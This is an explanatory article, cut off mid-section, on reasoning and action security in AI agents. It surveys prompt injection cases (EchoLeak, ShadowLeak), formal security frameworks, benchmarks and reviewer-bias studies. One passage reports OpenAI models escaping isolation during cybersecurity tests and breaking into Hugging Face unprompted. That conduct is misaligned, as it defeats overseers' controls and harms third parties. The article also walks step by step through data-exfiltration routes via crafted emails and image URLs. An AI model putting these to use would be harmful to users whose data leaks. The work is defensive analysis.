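# Security of Reasoning and Security of Actions in AI Agents

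## How an AI agent works and how an attacker reaches it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by using tools. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and on its own it can only produce text. The surrounding program turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email, running a command or fetching a web page. It then passes the result back to the model, which chooses the next step. People use agents to manage mailboxes, write software, book travel and make payments.

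The security problem comes from what agents read. An agent that handles email reads text from anyone who knows the address, so a stranger can send it instructions and hope it carries them out. Defenders address this in two ways. Reasoning security protects the model's conclusions against hostile text and keeps its thinking from revealing private information. Action security limits and checks what the agent does, so that it does little harm if someone fools it or it makes a mistake.

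### The agent loop

A task begins with a request from the user. The model reads it and usually writes a reasoning trace, intermediate text in which it works out what to do. It then writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. A program runs the tool and returns the result, called an observation. The model reads the observation and chooses what to do next. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of how attackers can get into such systems, describes this loop as ending when the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to go on.

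Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of each action as a formula:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

- aₜ is the action at step t, either a tool call with its inputs or a message to the user.
- f is the language model. The sign ~ means that the model draws the action at random from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can produce different actions on different runs. The dot stands for all the actions it could take, and the bar means "given".
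- p is the user's prompt, the request that started the task.
- Trₜ₋₁ is the trajectory so far: every earlier action paired with the observation that came back, from (a₁, obs₁) to (aₜ₋₁, obsₜ₋₁).
- Mₜ is memory, which persists across tasks and sessions. It holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's preferences and summaries of past conversations.

A second formula describes what happens outside the model: (Eₜ, obsₜ) = h(Eₜ₋₁, aₜ). E is the state of the part of the outside world that the agent can affect, such as a mailbox or a shopping cart, and h turns the previous state and the agent's action into a new state and an observation. The pair (aₜ, obsₜ) then joins the trajectory, and the loop runs again.

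The reasoning trace has no symbol here because the model produces it inside f, before the action. An attacker doesn't need access to f, because observations contain whatever outsiders have put in web pages and emails. If the agent saves some of that text to memory, it can also influence later sessions.

### Why outside text can work as an instruction

The formula lists p, Tr and M separately, but the program joins them into one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Developers insert markers to show where a tool's result begins and ends, but those markers are tokens too. The model learns in training to take them into account, but nothing in its architecture forces it to. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges."

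In prompt injection, the attacker exploits this by placing text in content the agent reads, so that the agent does something its user did not ask for.

The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task when the passage to translate contained an instruction to do something else, even if the prompt warned it about such tricks. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the attack after SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's input into a database command and the database executes part of that input. Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that one looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current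 architecture.

In these early cases the attacker was usually the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could instead put instructions in material that a system was likely to retrieve while serving someone else. They called this method indirect prompt injection. Their demonstrations worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read text on a web page that was invisible to the human reader. They also described how an injection could arrive by email and how it could persist between sessions in the system's memory.

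An instruction inside an email can be legitimate. If Alice tells her assistant to do what her colleague's message asks, the assistant should do it. Siu and colleagues criticize earlier definitions on this ground, because the same sentence about deleting a file can be a legitimate task or a breach, depending on who wrote it and what the user wanted. A filter that checks only the wording can't distinguish between the two.

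### Alice's assistant

Suppose Alice has an email assistant with three tools. It can read her mail, send mail and fetch web pages. It also holds her calendar, her account number and a reset code, which would let someone set a new password on one of her accounts. An attacker who knows nothing except her email address could proceed like this:

1. The attacker sends Alice an ordinary-looking email. One passage tells the reader to fetch an address on the attacker's website, with Alice's account number written into the address.
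2. Alice asks the assistant to summarize her new mail. This is p.
3. The assistant calls the mail tool (a₁), and the observation (obs₁) includes the attacker's email.
4. The model treats the passage as part of its job. Its next action (a₂) is a fetch, and the address contains the account number.
5. The attacker's server records the address of the request, as web servers normally do, and the attacker reads the number from the log.

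The assistant can then write a good summary, so Alice has no reason to suspect anything. The attacker did not guess a password or exploit a bug in the tools. A request to fetch a page also sends information out, although fetching looks like reading.

Willison (2025) describes the combination that makes such thefts possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Alice's assistant has all three. Removing any one would stop this theft but not every attack. Even without access to private data, the assistant could still follow a stranger's instructions and send embarrassing mail in Alice's name.

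### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial product, had a very similar weakness. It answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant material from their mail, files and chats and placing it in the model's context. Aim Labs, a security research group, found that one email from outside a company could make Copilot leak that material. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the public disclosure followed on June 11 under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711.

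*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the group's own account, traces the route of the data. The email arrived in an employee's mailbox. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the retrieval step could pull the email into the context alongside internal documents. The email's instructions led the model to pick out sensitive information and write it into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, and the request went through a Microsoft Teams service to the attacker's server without the employee having to click on anything.

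Microsoft's safeguards along this route each failed for a different reason. A classifier looked for injected prompts, but the attackers had worded the email as if it were meant for a human employee. Copilot removed external links from its answers but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those, the Teams service, would fetch content from other addresses on request.

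Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organizations rated the damage to confidentiality as high. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counted a small loss of integrity and judged that the flaw crossed from one security domain into another.

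Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. The theft took place in a researchers' demonstration, however, and Microsoft reported no evidence that criminals had used the attack. The demonstration is still good evidence that the attack worked against a deployed product with several defenses switched on. EchoLeak also complicates the idea of an "action", because Copilot leaked the data without calling a tool. It wrote an answer and the browser sent the data out, so a check on tool calls alone would have missed the leak.

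Another case from the same year, ShadowLeak, is closer to Alice's. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which was connected to a Gmail account, visit a web address that contained data from the inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring might have shown no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

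### Older ideas from computer security

Security engineers have long separated confidentiality from integrity. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means that only authorized parties can change data or direct what a system does. In Alice's case, integrity fails first, when a stranger directs her assistant, and confidentiality fails as a result, when her account number leaks.

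Least privilege is the rule that a program or user should have only the permissions it legitimately needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among its design principles. An assistant that is summarizing mail needs to read mail but arguably does not need to fetch web pages. Ravia also applies the rule to text, so an email from outside the company should not have access to the company's internal data merely because both are in the same context.

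A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

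Alice's assistant is in the compiler's position. The attacker chooses the address and the data to put in it, and the assistant supplies the permission to read the data and make the request. Ravia makes essentially the same comparison for EchoLeak, likening the email to a program with few rights that borrows the rights of a more powerful one. An ordinary permission check doesn't help much, because Alice's assistant is allowed to know her account number and to fetch pages.

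*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, introduced the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program or user to reach a protected resource. It must be impossible to bypass, resistant to tampering, and small enough for people to analyze and test thoroughly. A language model makes a poor reference monitor because it has billions of parameters and takes in the attacker's text along with its other input. This is the main argument for a runtime monitor outside the model that allows or denies each proposed tool call. Such a monitor still depends on its policy, the rules it uses to decide. In EchoLeak, the browser checked where the image came from, but its rules approved the Teams service.

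### How researchers measure defenses

Most evaluations report both the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Neither measure is enough on its own. For example, an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but its utility is also zero.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a common test bed made up of simulated applications. Each application has tools, user tasks (what the legitimate user wants) and injection tasks (what the attacker wants). The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same application, which gives 629 security cases in the first version.

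| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each case the benchmark inserts the attack text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. The agent then works on the user's task. Afterwards ordinary code checks the state of the environment, such as whether the money moved or the message was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool the judge too.

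The 2024 tests measured utility both with and without an attack. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate measures how often the attacker's specific goal is achieved. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's lack of ability rather than its security.

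The kind of attack matters at least as much. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is designed or refined against the particular defense. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that a defense against any one known attack is very easy to build. One defense they tried, repeating the user's request after every tool call, did reasonably well against their static attack. They doubted it would last, since an attacker could tell the model in advance to ignore later instructions. Even a mild form of adaptation, choosing the best of four ready-made attacks for each case, raised the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points. The success rate of static attacks is therefore best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve.

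Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's odds. If an attack works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for a hundred emails. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a message that fails once will probably fail again, but an attacker can vary the wording.

Researchers still use AgentDojo in 2026. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has over 900 combinations of user and injection tasks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers on it. *StepGuard* (2026) uses it with a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignores every instruction in outside content may look very safe on a test without helpful ones,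 and then fail at ordinary work where some are worth following.

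## What it means to secure reasoning, and what it means to secure actions

In the agent loop, the model f proposes an action and the function h carries it out in the outside world. Reasoning security concerns what happens inside f, while action security concerns the point between f and h where a program can still stop the proposed action.

Reasoning security has two parts:

- **Integrity of conclusions.** Outside text may inform the agent's decisions, but it can't take them over. The agent accepts instructions only from people entitled to give them, and irrelevant material doesn't change its judgments.
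- **Confidentiality of thinking.** The agent may use private information while it works, but its reasoning doesn't reveal that information to anyone who shouldn't have it.

Action security consists of the limits and checks that determine which proposed actions take effect, whatever reasoning produced them. Some are set before the agent starts, as when a developer gives Alice's email assistant no tool for deleting mail. Others apply during the task, as when a runtime monitor examines each tool call.

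An agent can have one kind of security without the other. If Alice's assistant is tricked by a stranger's email but cannot fetch web pages or send mail, its reasoning has failed, yet her account number is still safe. An assistant with unlimited permissions might ignore the same email, but her account number would be safe this time only because the model judged correctly.

The line between reasoning and action depends partly on how we define them. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) counts reasoning, reflection and tool use as three types of action, because each takes the agent's context and produces an output. That definition suits a survey of how agents solve problems. For security, it is more useful to define an action by its effect, as anything that changes the world outside the model, changes what the agent will remember, or sends information to someone.

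*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) draws a similar line in its Hierarchical Autonomy Evolution framework. The cognitive tier covers perception, reasoning and memory, the execution tier covers tools and their effects, and another tier covers groups of agents. The framework classifies indirect prompt injection by its cause, a model's inability to separate instructions from data, and so places it in the cognitive tier even though the damage occurs in the execution tier. A defender can still stop the attack in either tier.

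### Siu and colleagues: four properties that depend on context

Instead of judging an instruction by its wording, Siu and colleagues assess each action together with its execution context:

Cₜ = (p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ, Eₜ, S_auth,t, G)

The first four entries are the user's prompt, the trajectory, the memory and the state of the outside world. The other two concern sources. A source is anything that produces information, such as a person, a tool, a file or a web page. S_auth,t is the set of sources whose identity the system has verified at step t. G is a graph of permissions between sources. If G has no edge from Alice's account details to a stranger's server, the details must not go there.

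An action is secure in its context if it has four properties:

- **Task alignment.** The user's request is one the agent may accept, and the trajectory still serves it. A cooking assistant that has to order ingredients breaks this property if it starts shopping for a frying pan.
- **Action alignment.** The individual action serves the request. If the user wants recipe suggestions, searching a recipe database qualifies and opening the user's medical records does not.
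- **Source authorization.** The instructions that led to the action came from authenticated sources.
- **Data isolation.** Information moves only along edges in the permission graph. An assistant that tells one user another user's grocery budget breaks this property.

Nobody can yet check all of this reliably. Siu and colleagues handle the difficulty with oracle functions, a device similar to one in cryptography. An oracle specifies the right answer to a question without giving a method for finding it. They use five:

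- H_p extracts the objective, o₀, from the user's prompt.
- H_Tr returns 1 if the trajectory so far serves that objective and 0 if it doesn't.
- H_a does the same for a single action.
- I identifies the inputs that acted as instructions for the action.
- L traces an input to its sources.

Only I takes the model f as an input. A judge outside the agent can compare an action with a request, but finding out which sentence caused the action requires looking inside the model or inferring the cause from its behavior. Siu and colleagues call this an open problem in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Asking the model to name the instruction it followed might help, but its answer could be a rationalization. Source authorization is therefore mainly a property of reasoning. Data isolation is closer to a property of actions, since a monitor could check it from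 the labels on the data and the destination of the call.

Their main example is an instruction to delete the file with ID 13. Suppose Alice's assistant opens a document containing this instruction and then deletes the file. In one case, Alice wrote the document as a cleanup list and asked the assistant to carry it out. In the other, a stranger wrote it and Alice asked for a summary.

| Question | Alice's cleanup list | Stranger's document |
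|---|---|---|
| What is the objective? (H_p) | Carry out the list | Summarize the document |
| Which input led to the deletion? (I) | The line about file 13 | The line about file 13 |
| Who wrote it? (L) | Alice, authenticated | A stranger, not authenticated |
| Did the steps before the deletion serve the objective? (H_Tr) | Yes | Yes |
| Does the deletion serve it? (H_a) | Yes | No |
| Does data go anywhere it shouldn't? | No | No |
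| Result | Legitimate | Attack |

The tool call is identical in both columns, so a filter that sees only the call must either block Alice's cleanup or allow the attack. In the stranger's case, action alignment and source authorization fail, but task alignment still holds at the moment of deletion because H_Tr covers only earlier steps, and the assistant has only opened the document so far.

Siu and colleagues' formal definition includes an exception for delegation, as when a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website:

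secure(aₜ, Cₜ) ⇔ all of the following hold:

1. o₀ ∈ O and H_Tr(Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1
2. H_a(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1
3. for every source s of every instruction behind aₜ: s ∈ S_auth,t or H_a(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1
4. for every source s of the data in aₜ and every destination s′: (s, s′) ∈ R

O is the set of objectives that the agent may pursue, and R is the set of edges in the permission graph.

The exception makes condition 3, source authorization, redundant. Condition 2 already requires H_a to equal 1, and whenever it does, condition 3 is true no matter who gave the instruction. Siu and colleagues nevertheless say that each of the four properties is necessary.

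In one of their examples, a user asks the cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page includes an instruction to pay with the card ending in 9876. Paying by card serves the objective, so H_Tr and H_a both equal 1. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user should choose the card. But if the permission graph allows the card details to go to the shop, the case meets all four conditions and counts as secure.

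A repaired definition would have to specify the limits of what the user has delegated. A user who asks for a recipe lets the website choose the ingredients but not the card. The system would have to infer that limit from a request that probably doesn't mention cards.

Siu and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. For example, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a shared folder and later open the folder to everyone. Each step would serve the task, but together they would expose the file. Siu and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and found that every documented attack broke at least one of the four properties, but they don't claim that an agent with all four is safe.

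### Qu and colleagues: from intent to execution

A compiler translates a person's program into machine instructions, and it is correct if the machine then behaves as the program prescribes. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call for a similar standard for agents, which translate a user's request into actions on a computer. They divide what an agent does into three operations. In reasoning, the agent reads data and reaches a decision. In action construction, it selects a tool and fills in the inputs. In execution, software carries out the tool call.

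They trace the dangers to two sources, untrusted data and untrusted tools, and derive four integrity properties from them:

- **Instruction integrity.** Every action can be traced to an instruction from an authenticated user. The user may delegate to outside content, which then has authority only within the scope of that delegation. An agent breaks this property if it has to summarize an email and instead forwards files because the email told it to.
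- **Data flow integrity.** Data moves into tool calls only along permitted routes. Suppose a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate. An injected instruction in a log file makes the agent add passwords to the report. The recipient is correct, but the passwords shouldn't be there.
- **Judgment integrity.** Task-irrelevant material doesn't change the agent's decision, a condition that Qu and colleagues also write as an equation. An agent reviewing a scientific paper breaks it by giving a higher score because the paper calls itself the best in its field.
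- **Tool integrity.** A tool does what its description says and nothing else. An add-on that generates images breaks this property if it also copies the user's login key to a remote server.

Siu and colleagues cover malicious tools under task alignment, arguing that a false result from the tool will lead the trajectory off course. But the image generator can steal the key while producing exactly the picture the user wanted, and the trajectory will look normal. Tool integrity covers this case directly.

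The problem is practical because some agent frameworks let users install add-ons from strangers. In OpenClaw, an open-source framework, these add-ons are called skills. Qu and colleagues cite an audit by Liu and colleagues that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills. A vulnerability is not proof of malice, but Qu and colleagues also describe a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers planted over 1,000 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public registry.

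Qu and colleagues argue by cases that the four properties are enough:

1. At each step the agent reasons, constructs an action or executes one, so an adversary must corrupt one of these operations.
2. An adversary can corrupt reasoning by distorting a decision. Judgment integrity rules this out.
3. An adversary can corrupt action construction by causing the agent to choose a call the user didn't intend, or to fill it with data that shouldn't go there. Instruction integrity rules out the first and data flow integrity the second.
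4. An adversary can corrupt execution if the tool does something undeclared. Tool integrity rules this out.
5. With all four properties in place, the adversary has no way in.

The argument is a useful checklist, but its conclusion is narrower than it first appears. Qu and colleagues define a security violation as a mismatch between intent and effect that results from an attack, so the argument doesn't cover an agent that misunderstands the user or develops a harmful plan by itself.

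Judgment integrity also doesn't clearly cover lies about things that matter to the task, because it concerns material that doesn't alter the correct answer, such as self-praise in a paper. Suppose a seller's page gives a false battery life for a laptop. If battery life is relevant, the property arguably doesn't apply, and the agent can recommend the wrong laptop even if all four properties hold. If the false figure counts as irrelevant because it doesn't change the real battery, the agent would have to disregard it, but it can't do that without a way to find out that the figure is false. Checking facts against independent sources would help, but none of the four properties requires it.

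The argument also leaves out part of confidentiality. Data flow integrity applies to the inputs of tool calls, so a secret that is never passed to a tool can still appear in the reasoning trace.

### What a defense protects, and how it decides

Two distinctions are easy to confuse. One concerns what a defense protects, reasoning or action. The other concerns how it decides, by a fixed rule or by a learned judgment. A fixed rule is ordinary program logic that gives the same answer however persuasive the text is. A learned judgment comes from a trained model, which may be the agent's own model or a separate one. All four combinations exist, as these systems described by Qu and colleagues illustrate:

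| | Fixed rule | Learned judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Protects reasoning** | CaMeL derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so outside text can't change the plan | PromptArmor has a language model find and remove injected instructions before the agent reads the text |
| **Protects actions** | Progent blocks tool calls that a written policy doesn't permit | TaskShield has a language model judge whether each tool call serves the user's goal |

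A single system can belong in more than one cell. CaMeL, for example, also uses policies to restrict where data may go.

Like reasoning security, action security can lack hard guarantees. TaskShield checks actions from outside the agent, but it is still a language model reading text that an attacker may have influenced. Moving a learned judgment outside the agent gives it some independence, but not the guarantee of a fixed rule.

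*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) offers one such guarantee. People write safety rules in formal logic, and a monitor outside the model enforces them. Every state the system reaches will satisfy the rules, even if an adversary controls the model. The proof assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the system translates natural language faithfully into formal terms. It does not establish that the rules themselves are the right ones.

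Rules work best on things a program can compare exactly, such as recipients, amounts and file locations. Alice could have a rule that her assistant may write only to her contacts. This would stop it from mailing her account number to a stranger, but not from sending her employer an insulting message. A learned judge might detect that the message doesn't fit her request, but an attacker who knows about the judge can try to manipulate it too.

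Learned judgments also make mistakes when nobody is attacking. Siu and colleagues compare two defenses from the AgentDojo tests, a detector that looked for injected prompts and a filter that restricted the available tools. The detector reduced the targeted attack success rate by 86% and the filter by 88%, but the detector also cut benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%. Siu and colleagues treat both as approximations of action alignment, which obscures a difference that matters when choosing between them. The detector tries to keep the agent from being fooled, while the filter limits what a fooled agent can do. Both results come from static attacks, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

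Fixed rules on reasoning also have limits. CaMeL prevents a seller's web page from adding a tool call to the plan. But if the plan includes comparing products, a model still has to read the seller's page, and the page can influence the comparison.

### Cases that test the definitions

**A biased ranking.** Alice asks for the best headphones under a certain price. A shop's page contains flattering text that has no bearing on quality, and this text leads the assistant to rank that shop's product first. The assistant makes no forbidden call, and its answer serves her request. Unless the flattery counts as an instruction, the case satisfies all four of Siu and colleagues' properties. It fails judgment integrity, so it is a breach of reasoning security. Action security can do little except limit the loss. Requiring Alice's approval before a purchase may not help, because she will probably approve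 the product her assistant recommended.

Suppose Alice asks an assistant whether the account number on a form is hers. The assistant writes her real number in its reasoning trace, compares the two, and answers only "yes". If the program then discards the trace, nobody learns anything new. If it stores the trace in a log that support staff can read, the number has leaked, even though the model made no tool call and its answer was harmless. Confidentiality therefore depends on who can read the trace. The developer could either train the model to leave the number out of its trace or restrict access to the log. Restricting access is a fixed rule that protects the confidentiality of the reasoning without changing how the model reasons.

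When the stranger's email makes Alice's assistant fetch a web address containing her account number, the request is both an action and a leak. Under data isolation, the web server counts as a destination, so it needs permission to receive the number. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, is harder to classify because the answer went first to an employee who was entitled to see the data. Action security therefore has to cover what other software, such as the employee's browser, automatically does with the agent's output.

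Siu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a malicious document and writes to its memory that a certain user has temporary administrator rights over all databases. In a later session, the agent retrieves the note and gives that user access. Saving the note was an action, though it may have looked like routine record-keeping. It caused harm later, when the agent's reasoning treated a stranger's claim as a fact about permissions. Zhang and colleagues call this state corruption, in contrast to attacks that affect only a single interaction.

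A monitor can check the note when the agent saves it, and the agent can treat the note with suspicion when reading it back, but only if the program has kept a label showing where the note came from. Siu and colleagues point out that tests can't detect this kind of attack if they clear the memory between tasks.

An agent can take a permitted action for a bad reason. Alice allows her assistant to forward invoices to her accountant without asking her. A stranger sends a fake invoice with an instruction to forward it urgently, and the assistant obeys. Instruction integrity has failed, because Alice delegated invoice handling, but not the decision about which strangers to trust. Action security has worked as specified, because the message went to a permitted recipient.

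The definition of action security deliberately excludes the agent's reason for acting. A monitor can therefore check actions without understanding the model, but an attacker who fools the agent can make it take any action the policy permits. Alice could reduce this risk with a narrower policy, such as one that allows forwarding invoices only from known suppliers, but she would have to update it whenever she hired a new supplier.

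In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had manipulated the models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed."

Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, distinguish endogenous threats, which stem from flaws in the agent itself, from exogenous threats, which come from external adversaries. The July incident was largely endogenous. Siu and colleagues' account can cover such cases because an agent that sets its own objective is the source of the instruction and has no authority to give it. Qu and colleagues' argument by cases doesn't apply because there was no attacker, although the break-in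 would still violate instruction integrity as they word it.

Protection against hostile text would not have been enough in the July incident, because the main problem was how the models themselves pursued their task. This is usually called a failure of alignment, meaning that a model doesn't pursue the aims its developers intended. Action security already covers this case, because a block on outside connections, if it holds, stops an agent whether a stranger has fooled it or it has exceeded its task unprompted. The models got past the controls, so the incident was also a failure of action security.

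## How an agent's reasoning is manipulated

An attacker who controls part of what an agent reads can corrupt its reasoning in several ways. The agent may mistake the attacker's text for an instruction or for its own earlier thinking. It may also keep working on the user's task but make wrong judgments because of the text. If the agent saves the text to memory, the damage may not appear until weeks later, during a different task.

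### Data mistaken for instructions

Markers in a model's input assign each part a role, such as user, tool result or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer a passage's role from how it is written rather than from its markers. They built probes that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a passage. The probes classified injected text that imitated a user as user text, even inside a tool result. The degree of confusion, measured before the model wrote any output, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

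If this is right, a stranger's email can steer Alice's assistant by sounding like Alice. One possible remedy is to restrict what the model can output. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that chooses from a fixed list of actions instead of writing text. A program gives Jev the list and a description of the situation, and Jev returns its choice and a probability for each action. An attacker can't make Jev invent an action, but might still get it to pick a harmful one from the list.

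Wu and Lim rebuilt 510 cases from InjecAgent, a public benchmark of prompt injections, by combining 30 attacker goals with 17 user tasks. In the main tests, Jev had three options after reading a planted instruction: finish the user's task, use the same tool again, or take the attacker's action. It chose the attacker's action in 9 cases (1.8%). On average, the planted text raised the probability of that action by 0.043. No attacks succeeded when the planted text also included a demand to ignore all previous instructions, which strengthens attacks on some text-writing models.

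The attacker then got access to Jev's probabilities and 24 attempts to reword each attack. This raised the number of successes to 18 (3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 10%). A case counted as a success only if Jev chose the attacker's action in at least three of five fresh runs. Most successes came in cases where Jev had been nearly undecided before the attack. When Jev had clearly preferred a safe action and the planted text was only part of a longer tool result, the attack worked in 1 of 468 cases.

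These are low rates for an attacker who can see the model's scores. But Wu and Lim didn't run a text-writing model on the same cases, so the results don't show that Jev is safer than an ordinary agent. They also measured only the choice of action, not whether the attacker could have completed a harmful task. And 14 of the 18 successes involved a single attacker goal, sending out emergency services, so the average is a poor estimate of the success rate for any particular action.

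### The judgment integrity equation

An attacker can also profit from an agent that does exactly the task its user requested. Qu and colleagues' judgment integrity property covers this case. Qu and colleagues write it as:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

- q is the user's query, such as a request to score a paper.
- d is the untrusted data the agent has to read to answer it, here the paper.
- δ is the material that the attacker adds, and ⊕ means adding it to the data.
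- J is the agent's decision, which could be a score, a ranking, or a choice between accepting and rejecting.

The equation must hold for every task-irrelevant δ. An addition is task-irrelevant if it doesn't change the answer that a correct reasoner would give.

Suppose a user asks an agent to score a paper from 1 to 10, and the agent gives it a 5. The paper's author then adds a sentence claiming that leading experts widely regard it as the best work in the field. The experiments and proofs have not changed, so a correct reasoner would still give it a 5. If the agent now gives it a 7, J(q, d ⊕ δ) is 7 while J(q, d) is 5, and the agent has broken judgment integrity. A filter that detects instructions would miss the added sentence because it contains none.

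Because a language model's output is partly random, a test of the equation has to compare average scores, or the whole distribution of scores, over many runs. The result also depends on what J stands for. Jev usually satisfied the equation when J was the action it chose, but often violated it when J was the set of probabilities. Satisfying the equation doesn't make an agent a good judge, since a reviewer that gives every paper a 5 satisfies it perfectly.

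*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the reasoning trace, which it treats as a chain of steps ending in an answer. The chain is safe if it is logically consistent, no longer than the problem warrants, and resistant to manipulation, meaning that injected content doesn't divert the reasoning toward an outcome the attacker controls. The paper's taxonomy lists nine kinds of error, including dropped constraints, logical fallacies, endless loops and premature conclusions.

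This covers some attacks that Qu and colleagues' equation misses. For example, an attacker might make a model reason in circles to run up its owner's computing bill. If the model still gives the right answer, J doesn't change, even though the chain was unsafe. Any of the nine errors can also occur without an attacker, so finding one in a trace doesn't prove manipulation.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

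Qu and colleagues' definition requires a correct answer to compare against. For spam detection, people can label a set of emails and treat those labels as correct. But there are no agreed correct scores for scientific papers, and research on AI reviewers shows how much this matters.

In a case study in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), an AI reviewer gave a paper 3 out of 10, a rejection. Only the presentation was then changed, while the two datasets, five methods and numerical results stayed the same. The reviewer gave the revised paper 6, a weak acceptance, and repeated some of the new language about the paper's importance.

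The effect also appears beyond that one illustrative paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which language models rewrote a random sample of 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Three reviewer models scored the papers before and after rewriting, and each raised scores more often than it lowered them.

Some of these changes may have been relevant to the task because they made the papers clearer. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a similar experiment with rewritten papers, gave its AI reviewers instructions that were based on those of major conferences and included a score for clarity. A clearer paper deserves a higher clarity score and perhaps a higher overall score, but not a higher score for evidence. In the case study, however, every sub-score rose.

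*When AI reviews science* (2026) reports that labeling a paper as coming from a prestigious institution raised AI referees' scores by 0.25 on average, while naming a less prestigious one lowered them by 0.72. Prestige might help predict a paper's quality, but a conference that hides authors' names has decided that it shouldn't count. In the same experiments, cautious wording lowered scores by 0.39 on average, though a correct reasoner might raise them, because caution is often a sign of careful work.

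What counts as irrelevant depends partly on what the person setting the task wants the agent to consider. A conference could specify this for each criterion, for example by stating that a paper's wording may affect its score for clarity but not for soundness. Judgment integrity would then depend on a written specification, much as action security depends on a policy. The specification would probably still leave many borderline cases.

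Qu and colleagues anticipate the objection that judgment integrity is too vague to be useful. They concede that it is harder to formalize than their other properties, but argue that this is a reason to state it explicitly, because doing so exposes a gap in existing defenses. This is a good reason to have the concept, but it doesn't settle who decides what is irrelevant. For now, the property is most useful for content that almost everyone would agree is irrelevant, such as an author's praise for their own paper or a false rule planted in an email.

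### Reasoning Hijacking

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, studied false rules of this kind. They contrast their attack with goal hijacking, in which injected text gives the model a different task. An attack counts as reasoning hijacking if it meets three conditions:

1. The user's stated task stays the same.
2. No injected text directly commands a particular label or a different task.
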